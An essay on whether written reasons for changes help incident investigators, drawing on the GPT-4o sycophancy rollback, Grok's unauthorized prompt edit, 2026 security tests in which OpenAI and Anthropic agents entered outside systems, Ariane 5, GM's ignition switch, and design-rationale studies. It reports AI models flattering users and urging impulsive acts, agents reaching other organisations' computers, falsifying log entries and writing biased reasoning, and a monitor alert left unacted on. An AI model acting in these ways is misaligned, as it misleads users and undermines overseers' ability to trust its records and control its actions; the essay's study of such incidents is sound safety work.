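Investigators can delete a line from a prompt and test the result the same day. It is much harder to separate the effects of changes to a model's training, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

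OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, according to VentureBeat (2025). It also blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback", in a passage that Willison quotes. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes a combination of changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

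Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal (a score used in training to make some responses more likely than others) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

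If every team had written a note about its own change, an investigator would probably have read several good reasons and found no single change to blame. It would have been more useful to record the assumption that the main signal would stay strong enough to restrain the others. As with the photograph in the lamp refund, each decision relied on something another decision could weaken. Testing OpenAI's explanation properly would require training the model again without the new signal, and OpenAI does not report doing so. When ablation requires retraining, written assumptions may be more useful because they can suggest which combinations of changes to test first.

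The immediate repair didn't depend on any of this. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it was still trying to understand what had gone wrong. To roll back, it needed a saved copy of the old model and some confidence that the old model was better.

The reason for the *launch* mattered much more to the later repairs. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the formal evaluations looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the update. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back but released it because of the positive signals from users.

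The people who made the decision had heard the testers' doubts but given them too little weight, so OpenAI now allows problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process. If the doubts had never reached the decision-makers, OpenAI would instead have needed a better way of passing on warnings. This is the clearest case among these investigations of a reason shaping the remedy, although OpenAI does not say whether it took the reason from notes or from people's memories.

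### The Grok prompt edit

xAI's account of a failure in May 2025 gives the time of a change quite precisely but no reason for it. Its chatbot, Grok, had begun to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement that Gizmodo quotes, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a further admission that the company's review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

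xAI needed only the edit and its timing to find the cause. The word "unauthorized" is a partial answer to the question about intention, since it means the company had not approved the change. It does not show what the person who made the edit was trying to achieve, or whether anyone had asked for it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

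The remedies dealt with access and detection. xAI said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, publish Grok's system prompts and, according to Space Daily, set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Those steps are reasonable whatever the motive was, but they may not be enough if employees had a continuing reason to bypass review. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. In July, xAI removed another directive from the prompt after the episode described in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

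A rule requiring a reason for every edit is unlikely to have produced an honest note from someone avoiding review. It might still have helped xAI notice the edit sooner if software had compared the live prompt with the list of approved changes and flagged any mismatch. That check would work just as well without reasons in the list.

### Agents that entered outside systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The investigations into these incidents were far larger than the earlier ones, and much of the work was finding out what the run logs contained.

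Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, staff came across a set that the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no other case as serious.

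The OpenAI records were difficult in other ways. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe examining about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI's offices. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate the order of events. Most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The investigators left most of the reading to AI agents because there was so much text, and these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

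Under these conditions, it was hard to establish even what had happened. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the models, their instructions, their actions and their reasoning. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the scope, so the investigation was not meant to explain why staff had set up the tests as they did.

The companies give some of those reasons. Both had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have, because they wanted to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI also explains in its technical report that the test machines could reach an internal store of software packages because some tasks required the agents to install software. The store was supposed to let them do so without contacting public sites directly.

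Anthropic says that testing without safeguards is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, so its decision to test this way depended on containment. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and neither company noticed until July. The support manager at the lamp shop relied on the $50 limit in much the same way. The reason for testing without safeguards also rules out the simplest fix, since switching them back on would defeat the purpose of the tests. Anthropic has concentrated on containment and monitoring instead.

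The same network setting can be a mistake in one test and deliberate in another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A list of network settings would not distinguish that incident from Anthropic's own tests, where the access was a mistake. But the prompt in Anthropic's tests told the model that it had no internet access, so an investigator could find the contradiction by comparing the prompt with the network. Investigators can sometimes learn what developers intended from the instructions they gave an agent, even when nobody has written a rationale.

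Reasons written during the event can mislead, too. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September, after further experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their beliefs. A model's reasoning differs from an engineer's note, but investigators need to check both against other evidence.

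In the OpenAI case, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 11 days before the main incident began. Responders traced the activity to a security test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI reports this advice but not the reasons for it, and says that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The staff may have believed that the test machines were safely isolated, in which case they needed better information. Or they may have understood the risk and thought the results were worth it, which would call for a different rule about when to stop. Because knowing the outcome affects people's memories, a sentence written on 27 June would be better evidence of their reasons than an interview in August. But a change record would not have prompted anyone to write that sentence, because the staff had decided to leave the test running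 unchanged.

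## Has a missing reason held up accident investigations outside AI?

Inquiries in older industries describe those industries' records in more detail than AI companies usually describe their own. Engineers working on the Ariane 5 rocket did not explain in its software why they had left part of it unprotected, but investigators found the cause of the rocket's failure within weeks. At General Motors (GM), an engineer changed a car part without changing its number, and investigators spent years looking for the cause of the cars' failures.

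### The unprotected variable in Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures how the rocket is pointing and moving. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software.

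During the flight, the software tried to convert a number called BH, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a smaller format that cannot hold values above 32,767. BH had grown too large, so the conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any error of this kind. The back-up unit had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

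The engineers had foreseen this type of error, found seven variables that could cause it, and protected four. They did not protect all seven because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They left out BH and two others because they believed each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision.

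The belief about BH was true of Ariane 4, which used much the same software, because on that rocket's trajectory BH could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. It also didn't need the calculation in flight, since the purpose was to align the unit before lift-off. Ariane 4 kept the calculation running into the flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which it had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation, but its developers kept this feature so that the two rockets would have software in common.

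### Six weeks to an answer

The Board found no reference in the source code to the justification for leaving the three variables unprotected. It wrote that because the project had so much other documentation, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The reason may still have been written down elsewhere. The Board recommended giving "justification documents" the same attention as code, and its chairman praised the project's documents as complete and traceable. It is unclear whether the Board learned the reason from those documents or from the project teams, who gave it presentations.

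Either way, the gap did not delay the Board for long. It began work on 13 June and dated its report 19 July, 45 days after the failure. During its inquiry, it also examined other flight software and the electrical system. The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996) presented the findings four days after the report's date.

Searchers recovered both units, and the units' memory showed exactly what had failed. A simulation with the real trajectory reproduced the whole chain of events. This left the Board with only a narrow question about intentions, which people from several organisations could answer.

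The Board did have to guess why the developers had kept the alignment feature. It wrote that they had "presumably" done so because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The uncertainty did not affect the repair, which was to switch the feature off at lift-off.

### The switch with an unchanged number

Some GM cars had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes a statement of facts that GM admitted. By then the company had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from inflating.

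In April 2006 the engineer in charge of the switch approved a version with a longer plunger, the part that holds the key in position. The engineer also directed that the new version keep the old part number, so nobody could tell the two apart without opening them. GM's investigators knew nothing of this when they began comparing crashes:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The engineer in charge of the switch denies having approved a change to it. |
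| August 2011 | GM assigns an investigator, who learns that the airbag failures seem limited to Cobalts from the 2005 to 2007 model years. |
| May 2012 | GM staff test switches in a salvage yard. Cars built after some point in 2006 need more force to turn the key. |
| April 2013 | A lawyer for a crash victim's family produces X-rays of an old and a new switch. |
| October 2013 | The supplier's documents confirm the change of 2006. |
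| February 2014 | GM announces the first recall. |

According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), one GM engineer noticed that the airbag problems stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered, correctly, whether the switch was different. But the unchanged part number seemed to rule that out. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM had hired to find out why the recall took so long, told a Senate subcommittee that the unchanged number had led to "years of confusion" about why cars with apparently identical switches had such different accident records (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

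In early 2012 the investigator asked the engineer what might explain the difference between older and newer cars. The engineer again denied any relevant change, which set the investigation back further. The change came to light through a lawsuit over a woman's death in Georgia. On 29 April 2013 her family's lawyer showed the engineer the X-rays, in which the plunger from her car was visibly shorter. The engineer still denied knowing of a change, but took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. McSwain Engineering's *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) gives a turning force of 9.24 newton-centimetres for a switch from 2005 and 17.57 for a new replacement. GM's specification required at least 15.

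Sources disagree about how unusual it was to leave the part number unchanged. The trade magazine Auto Service World argued that manufacturers commonly track small changes by the drawing's revision number, and that a new part number for every revision would cause chaos in the supply chain. But GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that a new number for this change should have been standard practice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM inquiry into defective ignition switch draws fire* (2014). GM had assigned a new number for an earlier modification, which fixed a fault that stopped cars from starting, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.

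GM admitted that it had documented the change internally and that other engineers knew about it. A March 2007 note in the file of an inquiry into a different problem mentioned the stronger plunger and the engineer who had approved it. An investigator who found that note would have had the answer four years before the formal investigation began. The lamp shop's refund limit presented the same difficulty, because its history was in a system that the investigator might not think to search.

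### How much of the delay came from the missing record?

GM's investigator worked for about 20 months without knowing that the switch had changed. The part number doesn't explain all of that time, or the whole delay before the recall. By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the weak switch could disable the airbags, which was enough to justify a recall. They delayed it partly because they wanted a "complete root cause" that would explain why newer cars seemed safe. The missing change record therefore prolonged the delay mostly because GM chose to wait for that explanation.

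The X-rays gave GM its explanation, but the company hired an expert to confirm it and took about another ten months to recall the cars. At a hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), Representative Michael Burgess called the affair an "analysis problem" rather than an evidence problem. GM was not solely responsible. The committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes opportunities that the federal safety regulator missed.

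The unchanged part number caused trouble even after the new switch was known about. GM's slides for its recall decision (General Motors, 2014) gave early November 2006 as the likely date when factories began using the new switch, but GM had not confirmed this. One proposal was to replace the switch only in cars built before that month, so an error in the date could have left dangerous cars on the road. Gardner Web's *New GM Ignition Switch Risk* adds that shops could still be selling the old switch as a spare part, because it had the same number as the new one.

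### What each kind of record would have changed

In GM's case, an ordinary change record would have given investigators most of what they needed. An entry reading "April 2006: longer plunger, more force needed to turn the key" would have explained why the failures stopped and led investigators to the force of the switch years before anyone tested cars in a salvage yard. Adding a reason would have revealed little more about the cause, since the purpose of a stronger plunger is fairly obvious.

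The reason for keeping the old part *number* was still unclear after Valukas's team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, and the engineer claimed not to remember the decision. GM needed someone else to check such decisions if the engineer meant to hide the earlier mistake, or a clearer rule about what counts as a small change if the engineer thought this one didn't need a new number. According to WardsAuto's *GM Pledges to Fix Safety ‘Failures,’ But Questions Remain*, GM responded that one person would no longer be in charge of ordering part changes. That is sensible under either explanation, so GM could choose it without knowing which was true.

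This case weakens the argument that investigators can always ask the people involved. Ariane's partners had made their decision jointly, and the Board got a usable explanation within weeks. GM's investigators relied on one engineer, who gave them a false answer, whether from poor memory or dishonesty. A written reason would have protected them if the engineer had forgotten, but it would have done little if the engineer was lying.

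Ordinary correspondence sometimes preserves the reason for a decision. In emails from early 2002, the supplier warned that strengthening the original switch could strain its other components, raise its cost and delay production. The engineer told the supplier to carry on because he didn't want to harm the switch's electrical performance or slow the schedule. These emails explain much of why GM accepted a switch that failed its own specification, but they leave some questions open. The Center for Auto Safety complains in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) that Valukas never established who had put the short plunger into production when a design with a longer one already existed in 2001.

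### Preventing an accident and explaining it

Before Ariane 5 flew, a reviewer would have had to pick the variable BH out of a huge amount of software and paperwork, with nothing to suggest that it mattered. After the flight, the Board could identify it directly from the memory of a recovered unit. A justification next to the code would therefore have saved the Board very little time, though it might have prevented the loss of the rocket.

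Whether it would have done so depends on the wording. A busy reviewer might well have accepted a comment such as "BH has a large margin of safety". "BH stays below the limit on Ariane 4's trajectory" would have been much better, because anyone who knew Ariane 5's trajectory could have checked it. But the engineers may not have been able to write that sentence. The Board found no evidence that they had used any trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so a reviewer working from that document would have had nothing to compare the comment with.

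Two other precautions would have depended less on knowing anyone's reasons. The Board wanted the specification to state the unit's operating limits, which would have exposed the conflict with the new trajectory even without an explanation of the limits. It also concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have revealed the failure. The developers had planned to include the real units in their full simulations but decided against it in 1992, for four reasons that the Board could still list. The Board judged all four technically valid but still considered the decision risky. Having the reasons had not been enough, and the Board asked that future reviews examine the substance of arguments instead of confirming that checks had been done.

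GM's engineers made a false assumption that was even more visible. In 2005 GM told the press that it did not consider the accidental shut-offs a safety concern. A newspaper mocked the idea, and a manager working on the Cobalt privately disagreed with it. Engineers had already rejected several repairs as not offering "an acceptable business case". Anyone at GM could have challenged this reasoning, but it left out the most important fact, that turning the key also disabled the airbags. The engineers deciding what to do about the switch had not realised this, so a fuller note from them would probably have repeated the mistake unless someone who understood the airbags had read it.

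The Ariane case suggests that, for teams running AI agents, a recorded assumption is most useful when someone reuses or changes the part that depends on it. The payments engineer at the lamp shop was in that position on 10 March, as is anyone who keeps an old prompt after a model swap. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o when it updated the model in April 2025, much as GM kept the same part number, so an investigator who had recorded only the name could not have told the sycophantic version from the one before it.

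### The limits of two cases

These two inquiries are well known partly because something was wrong with the records, so they cannot show how often a missing reason delays an investigation. The difference between Ariane's 45 days and GM's several years also cannot measure the value of any record, because the cases differ in too many other ways. The Ariane Board had one highly visible failure, good telemetry and partners who wanted to fly again, while GM had scattered crashes over a decade, lawsuits to defend and staff who had deliberately kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers. Simulation also reproduced the Ariane failure faithfully, but rerunning an AI agent may not reproduce its failure.

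A fairer estimate would need a sample of inquiries chosen without regard to their records, including those in which investigators had the reasons but gained nothing from them. Even that estimate would miss much of how recorded reasons help prevent accidents. If a comment in the code had led someone to protect BH in 1995, this kind of accident would not have happened, and probably no published report would have mentioned the comment.

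## Do engineers use recorded reasons when they have them?

GM had a note about the stronger plunger on file in 2007, but it didn't help the investigators who started work four years later. A written reason helps only if someone finds it and it answers their question. Since the late 1980s, researchers have occasionally observed engineers at work and counted the questions they had about a design. In some of these studies the engineers looked for reasons, but in others they rarely asked for them.

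### A past design and its documents

Karsenty (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, studied designers who had to reuse an earlier solution to a mechanical engineering problem. They had documents that described the solution and gave the reasons for its design decisions. Karsenty looked at what questions the designers asked and how many the documents could answer.

The documents answered 41% of the questions, according to the summary in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (Sutcliffe and Ryan, 1997). They covered why the earlier team had made a decision and what the other choices had been. The unanswered 59% included questions about the properties of interfaces and how the device carried out its functions. Some other summaries treat the 41% as a share of only the questions about reasons. That would be a worse result, because the documents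 were meant to answer those questions.

An investigator at the lamp shop who had only ADR 14 would run into similar trouble. The record gives the reason the refund limit went up to $200. It doesn't cover whether the limit applies to each order or each customer, whether the payment software checks for an earlier refund, or whether the model receives the customer's photograph or just a note that one is attached. The investigator would have to get these facts about how the system works from a specification or by testing the software.

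Horner and Atwood (2006), in *Design Rationale*, offer a more general explanation for such gaps. People record reasons for later readers, so they usually can't tell whether what they write will be useful. A team also discusses the ideas that matter to its current problem, which may not be the ones a later reader needs. Horner and Atwood argue from theories of design, without measurements, but their explanation fits what happened to Karsenty's designers.

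Documents that answer 41% of designers' questions are well worth having if the original designers have left, but if they are still nearby, it may be quicker to ask them everything. The percentage also gives every question the same weight, and it does not show whether the documents helped designers reuse the old solution better.

### Questions in design meetings

James Herbsleb and Eiji Kuwana analysed real software design meetings in three organisations for *Preserving Knowledge in Design Projects* (1993) and classified the questions the designers asked each other. Most were about the requirements, especially what the software was supposed to do. Questions about what the components would do, and how, were also fairly common. The designers seldom asked for the reasons behind a decision.

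Counting the questions designers ask in a meeting is a poor way to measure how much they need reasons. The people who made the earlier decisions may well be in the room, and anyone who was present at the time already knows why. Colleagues also give reasons without being asked, which the count misses. Much of the design doesn't exist yet, so designers can't ask about the reasons for it. Still, the result suggests that a team will make little use of its own notes while the work is fresh.

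### Engineers who inherit a design

Kuffner and Ullman (1990) gave three professional mechanical engineers the drawings and specifications of a finished product and asked them to change it. Two worked on a machine that dips aluminium plates into a bath to coat them, and the third on a plastic case for three small batteries. An examiner who knew the designs was there to answer questions. In just over five hours the engineers produced 372 questions and conjectures, a conjecture being a guess such as "I think this is for mounting." Kuffner and Ullman sorted them by the kind of information involved:

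| Kind | Example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | How wide is the frame on the inside? | 175 | 47% |
| Location | How close does the plate come to the edge? | 82 | 22% |
| Operation | Does the arm flip all the way out? | 74 | 20% |
| Purpose | Why is the tubing two inches wide? | 41 | 11% |

Purpose is the closest of these categories to rationale, but it is narrower because it covers what a part is for and not the alternatives the designers rejected. It was the smallest category, but the engineers depended on another person most in it. They got answers to 35 of their 41 questions and guesses about purpose, and the examiner gave 32 of those answers. Across all four categories, they got an answer 55% of the time. Kuffner and Ullman infer that the engineers were unsure of their guesses about purpose and couldn't settle them from the drawings or specifications.

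The engineers checked 154 conjectures of all kinds, and 39 of them, about a quarter, were wrong. The examiner corrected most of these. Kuffner and Ullman think that without these corrections, the engineers would probably have built the errors into the new design.

The examiner was a person, however, so Kuffner and Ullman go too far in concluding that engineers would use the same information if a computer stored it. People ask a helpful colleague things that they wouldn't search a file for. Kuffner and Ullman report that the engineers sometimes asked the examiner about things in the documents in front of them because asking was easier. Karsenty's study is the better guide to how designers use written reasons, and the designers in it did less well.

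The engineers also seem to have needed practice in asking. The first had no warm-up with the examiner, and 60% of that engineer's questions and guesses went unanswered. The other two did a warm-up task in which the examiner volunteered useful information, and 36% and 15% of theirs went unanswered. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first engineer had four changes to make instead of two, and the third worked on a different product. Still, people plausibly ask for reasons more often once they have learned they can get them. Conversely, an investigator who has opened a dozen comment fields and found "shorten prompt" or nothing will probably not open the next one, even if it contains the answer.

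### Reasons for an air-conditioning system

The fourth study, *Improving Design and Documentation by Using Partially Automated Synthesis* (Garcia, Howard and Stefik, 1994), focuses mainly on the readers of design documents. The researchers filmed people designing heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems for buildings. They also studied the people who had to understand the designs, such as architects, owners and engineers hired to represent owners. They report that readers often look in the documents for the reasons behind decisions and often don't find them. One cause is that designers write these documents while bidding for a contract they may not win, so they have good reason to spend little time on them.

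The counts are weaker evidence of frequent requests for rationale than the summary implies. In the written reviews by owners' representatives, Garcia and colleagues found 63 requests for clarification, such as how the vacuum pumps would be exhausted. Eleven requests challenged a choice, and only seven asked for a justification of the system's form, function or behaviour. Garcia and colleagues call requests for rationale frequent because they count "how" questions as well as "why" questions. That is defensible if rationale means everything that explains a design, but it is too broad for deciding whether to record the reasons for a change, because a good technical description would answer many of the "how" questions.

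When the reviewers did ask for reasons, they often seem to have done so because something surprised them. One wanted to know why a laboratory had 15 air changes an hour when 12 was "fairly normal". The designer replied, among other things, that a fume hood in a single laboratory needed 30. Another asked why the exhaust stacks were no taller than the building. An experienced reader knows what a normal design looks like and can ask only about the exceptions.

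Garcia and colleagues built a prototype around this regularity. Their software predicted a designer's choices from the requirements, building codes and common practice. When a prediction matched the designer's choice, the software could record the reason without asking. The method depends on the work being routine. System prompts have no equivalent of a building code, and few people could have predicted why the support manager deleted the line about photographs.

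The films also show that designers left out reasons even when they were thinking aloud for a researcher. To calculate the space that air ducts need, a designer has to decide how much air will flow and how fast. Both values affect the building's noise level and have to satisfy building codes, but the designers generally assumed a value and went on without mentioning it.

One of the filmed sessions is closer to an investigation than anything in the other studies. An owner had shelved an office building project and revived it five years later, after the original designer had left the company. A new designer had to understand the old design and then finish it. The published counts cover only the written reviews, so they leave out what this designer asked.

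### What the reader is trying to do

These findings are compatible because the people in the studies had different jobs. Herbsleb and Kuwana's designers were deciding what to build, so they asked what it should do. Kuffner and Ullman's engineers were altering an object somebody else had designed. They mostly needed its dimensions and layout, but also its purpose where a change might break something. Karsenty's designers had to decide whether an old solution would work again, which is hard without knowing why it was designed that way.

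Garcia and colleagues make a similar distinction among the readers of a single document. A city inspector who checks a design against the building code needs only the values in it. Someone who has to continue the design also needs to know how and why the designer arrived at them. A reader whose approval the design needs will bring their own experience to it, and will ask why the designer didn't do something else. An incident investigator has all of these aims at one time or another:

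| Aim | Questions, according to Garcia and colleagues | At the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | What? | Was the limit $200 on 2 April? |
| Understand | What, how and why? | How did the agent decide that the lamp was broken, and why had the manager deleted the line about photographs? |
| Agree | What, why, what if and why not? | Why not ask for a photograph only when a claim is above $50? |

The investigator's first day is therefore likely to resemble the inspector's, with most of the early questions about facts. Questions about reasons come later and are fewer, perhaps one for every ten questions of other kinds if Kuffner and Ullman's figures apply. Those figures come from only three mechanical engineers, though, so they are weak evidence about software.

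A small share of the questions can still have a large effect on the outcome. The lamp shop's investigator might ask thirty questions about orders, tools and model versions and only one about the manager's motive, but that one answer could determine the repair. All four studies count questions, and none measures how much depended on each answer.

### Which group an investigator belongs to

The further an investigator is from a change, the more they resemble the people who inherit a design. Suppose the engineer who swapped the model on 17 March is also on call when the complaint about the lamp arrives. That engineer is in much the same position as the designers in Herbsleb and Kuwana's meetings and doesn't need to look up the reason for the swap. But the same engineer doesn't know the payments team's reasons for the refund limit. Because an agent's behaviour depends on a prompt, a model and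 tools that different teams may control, an investigator can easily know the reasons for only some of the changes.

Time has a similar effect. Anthropic's investigators could presumably ask colleagues about a caching change that was only weeks old. Someone investigating the same code two years later, after a change of staff, would be in a position closer to that of the designer with the shelved office building. Investigators from outside the company are in that position even when a change is recent.

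All the engineers in these studies wanted a working design, so they needed sound reasons. An investigator also differs from them in often looking for a mistaken reason. The false sentence in ADR 14, about the agent asking for a photograph, would have misled anyone reusing the refund agent in another shop, but it is the most useful sentence in the file for an investigator. Karsenty's 41% may therefore underrate such documents for investigations, since a reader can find a wrong belief in a document that answers none of the questions they thought to ask. It may also overrate them, because Karsenty made the relevant documents available to the designers, while an investigator has to find the right one among hundreds of changes.

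Horner and Atwood expect recorded reasons to help after a breakdown, by letting designers reflect on which decisions contributed to it. They add that designers at that point are focused on understanding and fixing the problem. They use this to argue that recording should take little effort, but it also applies to reading the records. While an agent is still paying out refunds, the people on call will lower the refund limit first and probably open the old notes only once the incident review begins.

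The accounts Al Safwan and colleagues collected from developers are still the best evidence that people look for reasons when something has broken. But the accounts cover only times when a developer needed the reasons, so they cannot show how many faults the developers fixed without knowing the reasons.

### Few evaluations and little use

Burge's *Design rationale* (2008), which surveys evaluations of systems for recording reasons, concludes that after more than 30 years of work, many of the research projects, "if not most", had little or no empirical evaluation. Burge also found few studies of what practitioners need, and ran a small survey asking software developers how they imagined using recorded reasons. Their answers are weaker evidence than Karsenty's findings, because people are often wrong about what they will use. An earlier survey of design rationale systems, by William Regli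 and three colleagues (2000), had already noted that industry made little use of them.

Horner and Atwood ask why far more papers describe systems for recording design reasons than describe their successes. They attribute this partly to the fact that people who enter reasons get no sign of whether those reasons ever helped anyone. Branham, Harrison and McCrickard argue in *Making Design Rationale Matter* that researchers made the field irrelevant by ignoring the practical settings for which they first developed these methods. Both explanations could easily be right. *Understanding the Knowledge Needs of Designers During Design Process in Industry* reports minimal adoption of a broader group of tools that supply designers with knowledge, and suggests that the toolmakers may not have understood what designers need to know.

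Sutcliffe and Ryan taught about twelve software designers from one company to use QOC, the notation of questions, options and criteria, and had them try it on the design of a safety device for a gas jet. Eight months later, none of the seven who gave feedback had used it again, and none expected to. Management had not encouraged them to use it, and five said they had lacked the opportunity. Most of their work was adding features to existing software or producing new versions of it, and they felt QOC was for new designs.

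Judging by Kuffner and Ullman's results, people who modify existing software should be among those with the most use for recorded reasons. But these designers had none to read, because nobody had written any when the software was new. They could only have written reasons for their successors, and they thought QOC took too much time for the benefit. Sutcliffe and Ryan suggest starting with a library of recorded rationales, so that newcomers to the method can read some before they are asked to write any. A team that runs agents could start a small library by recording the reasons for the dozen settings people ask about most, while the people who chose those settings are still there.

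Deciding which reasons to keep is harder for incidents than for ordinary work. *The value of design rationale information* (2013) found that the value of an item in a rationale document depends on the kind of item and on what the reader is doing. Keeping only the items that readers had needed at least half of the time cut the documentation to about half its full size, averaged over the activities studied. That rule is sensible for work that people do every week, but in the lamp shop it could easily remove the sentence about photographs, which nobody would have needed before 2 April.

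In 1990 Kuffner and Ullman wrote that diagnosing design failures was an important task that deserved its own study. None of the four studies of engineers' questions gave participants that task. To test whether recorded reasons help, a researcher could give two groups of investigators the same failed agent, run log and change record, and give only one group the notes that explain the changes. The researcher could then compare how soon each group found the cause and whether its repair brought back the problem the original change had solved. Those results would matter more than the number of questions each group asked.

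## What does recording reasons cost, and when does it pay?

The software designers whom Sutcliffe and Ryan trained gave up QOC because they thought it took too much time for the benefit. Capture cost is the time and disruption that recording reasons imposes on the people making a change. Even supporters treat it as the main obstacle. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005), some of whom had helped to create QOC and the early software for IBIS, call it "the spectre haunting all design rationale efforts" in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*.

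### Who writes and who benefits

The best-known objection comes from a paper about a different kind of software, programs for group work (computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW). In *Why CSCW Applications Fail*, Grudin (1988) asked why companies had spent so much on these programs and got so little in return. One example is automatic meeting scheduling. A manager lists the people who should attend, and the program searches their electronic calendars for a time when everyone is free. The manager benefits, but the staff have to maintain calendars they would not otherwise keep. If they don't, the program treats every hour as free and books meetings that clash with their real commitments.

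People who record reasons are in the same position as the staff, but their reward is even more remote. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, citing a later chapter by Grudin on design rationale, argue that no designer will write good reasons purely for "a possibly unknown person at an unknown point in the future". MIT's Design Rationale Group (2010) adds that designers find documentation dull, although they are often delighted to explain the interesting parts of a design to each other. The support manager at the lamp shop knew on 3 March why the line about photographs had to be removed. Writing the reason down would have saved time only for someone else, a month later, and only if something went wrong.

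Grudin doubted that companies would solve the problem by ordering people to do the extra work, because few would rewrite job descriptions for one program. Staff may agree to do the work if someone shows them that the group gains overall. But Grudin thought it best to give everyone who uses the program some direct benefit, and to reduce the extra work or reward people for doing it.

A single note can be useful even if nobody else writes one, whereas a meeting scheduler is useless unless nearly everyone keeps a calendar, so the comparison between them is too pessimistic in this respect. An investigator could have spotted the false sentence in ADR 14, the payments engineer's record of the new refund limit, without any note from the support manager. A team can therefore start with a few people and a few kinds of change. Some people will also read their own notes, as when an engineer returns after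 a year to a setting they have forgotten.

### What a notation asks of its users

Writing a sentence is a small job compared with filling in a formal notation. Buckingham Shum and colleagues describe an earlier study of software designers who were learning QOC on paper. The designers had to juggle four mental tasks, which the researchers call unbundling, classification, naming and structuring. Suppose the payments engineer had said to a colleague, "Two hundred should be fine, the queue is awful and the agent checks photos anyway." To put this remark into QOC, the engineer would have to:

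- unbundle it into a proposal, a complaint about the queue and a claim about photographs
- classify each piece as a question, an option or a criterion, although the claim about photographs is none of these
- name the pieces briefly but clearly, for instance "few false claims get paid"
- structure them by linking each one to the ideas already on the page

The remark takes five seconds to say, and the conversation has probably moved on before the engineer finishes writing.

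A notation can also force its users to make decisions before they're ready. In a separate study, Buckingham Shum (1995) found that laying out distinct, competing options did not suit designers who were gradually developing a single complicated idea. Many people probably edit prompts this way, changing a sentence, trying it on a few conversations and then changing another, so they end up with one prompt and no list of rejected options. If a form then requires alternatives, they may well make some up, and an investigator would be worse off with invented alternatives than with none.

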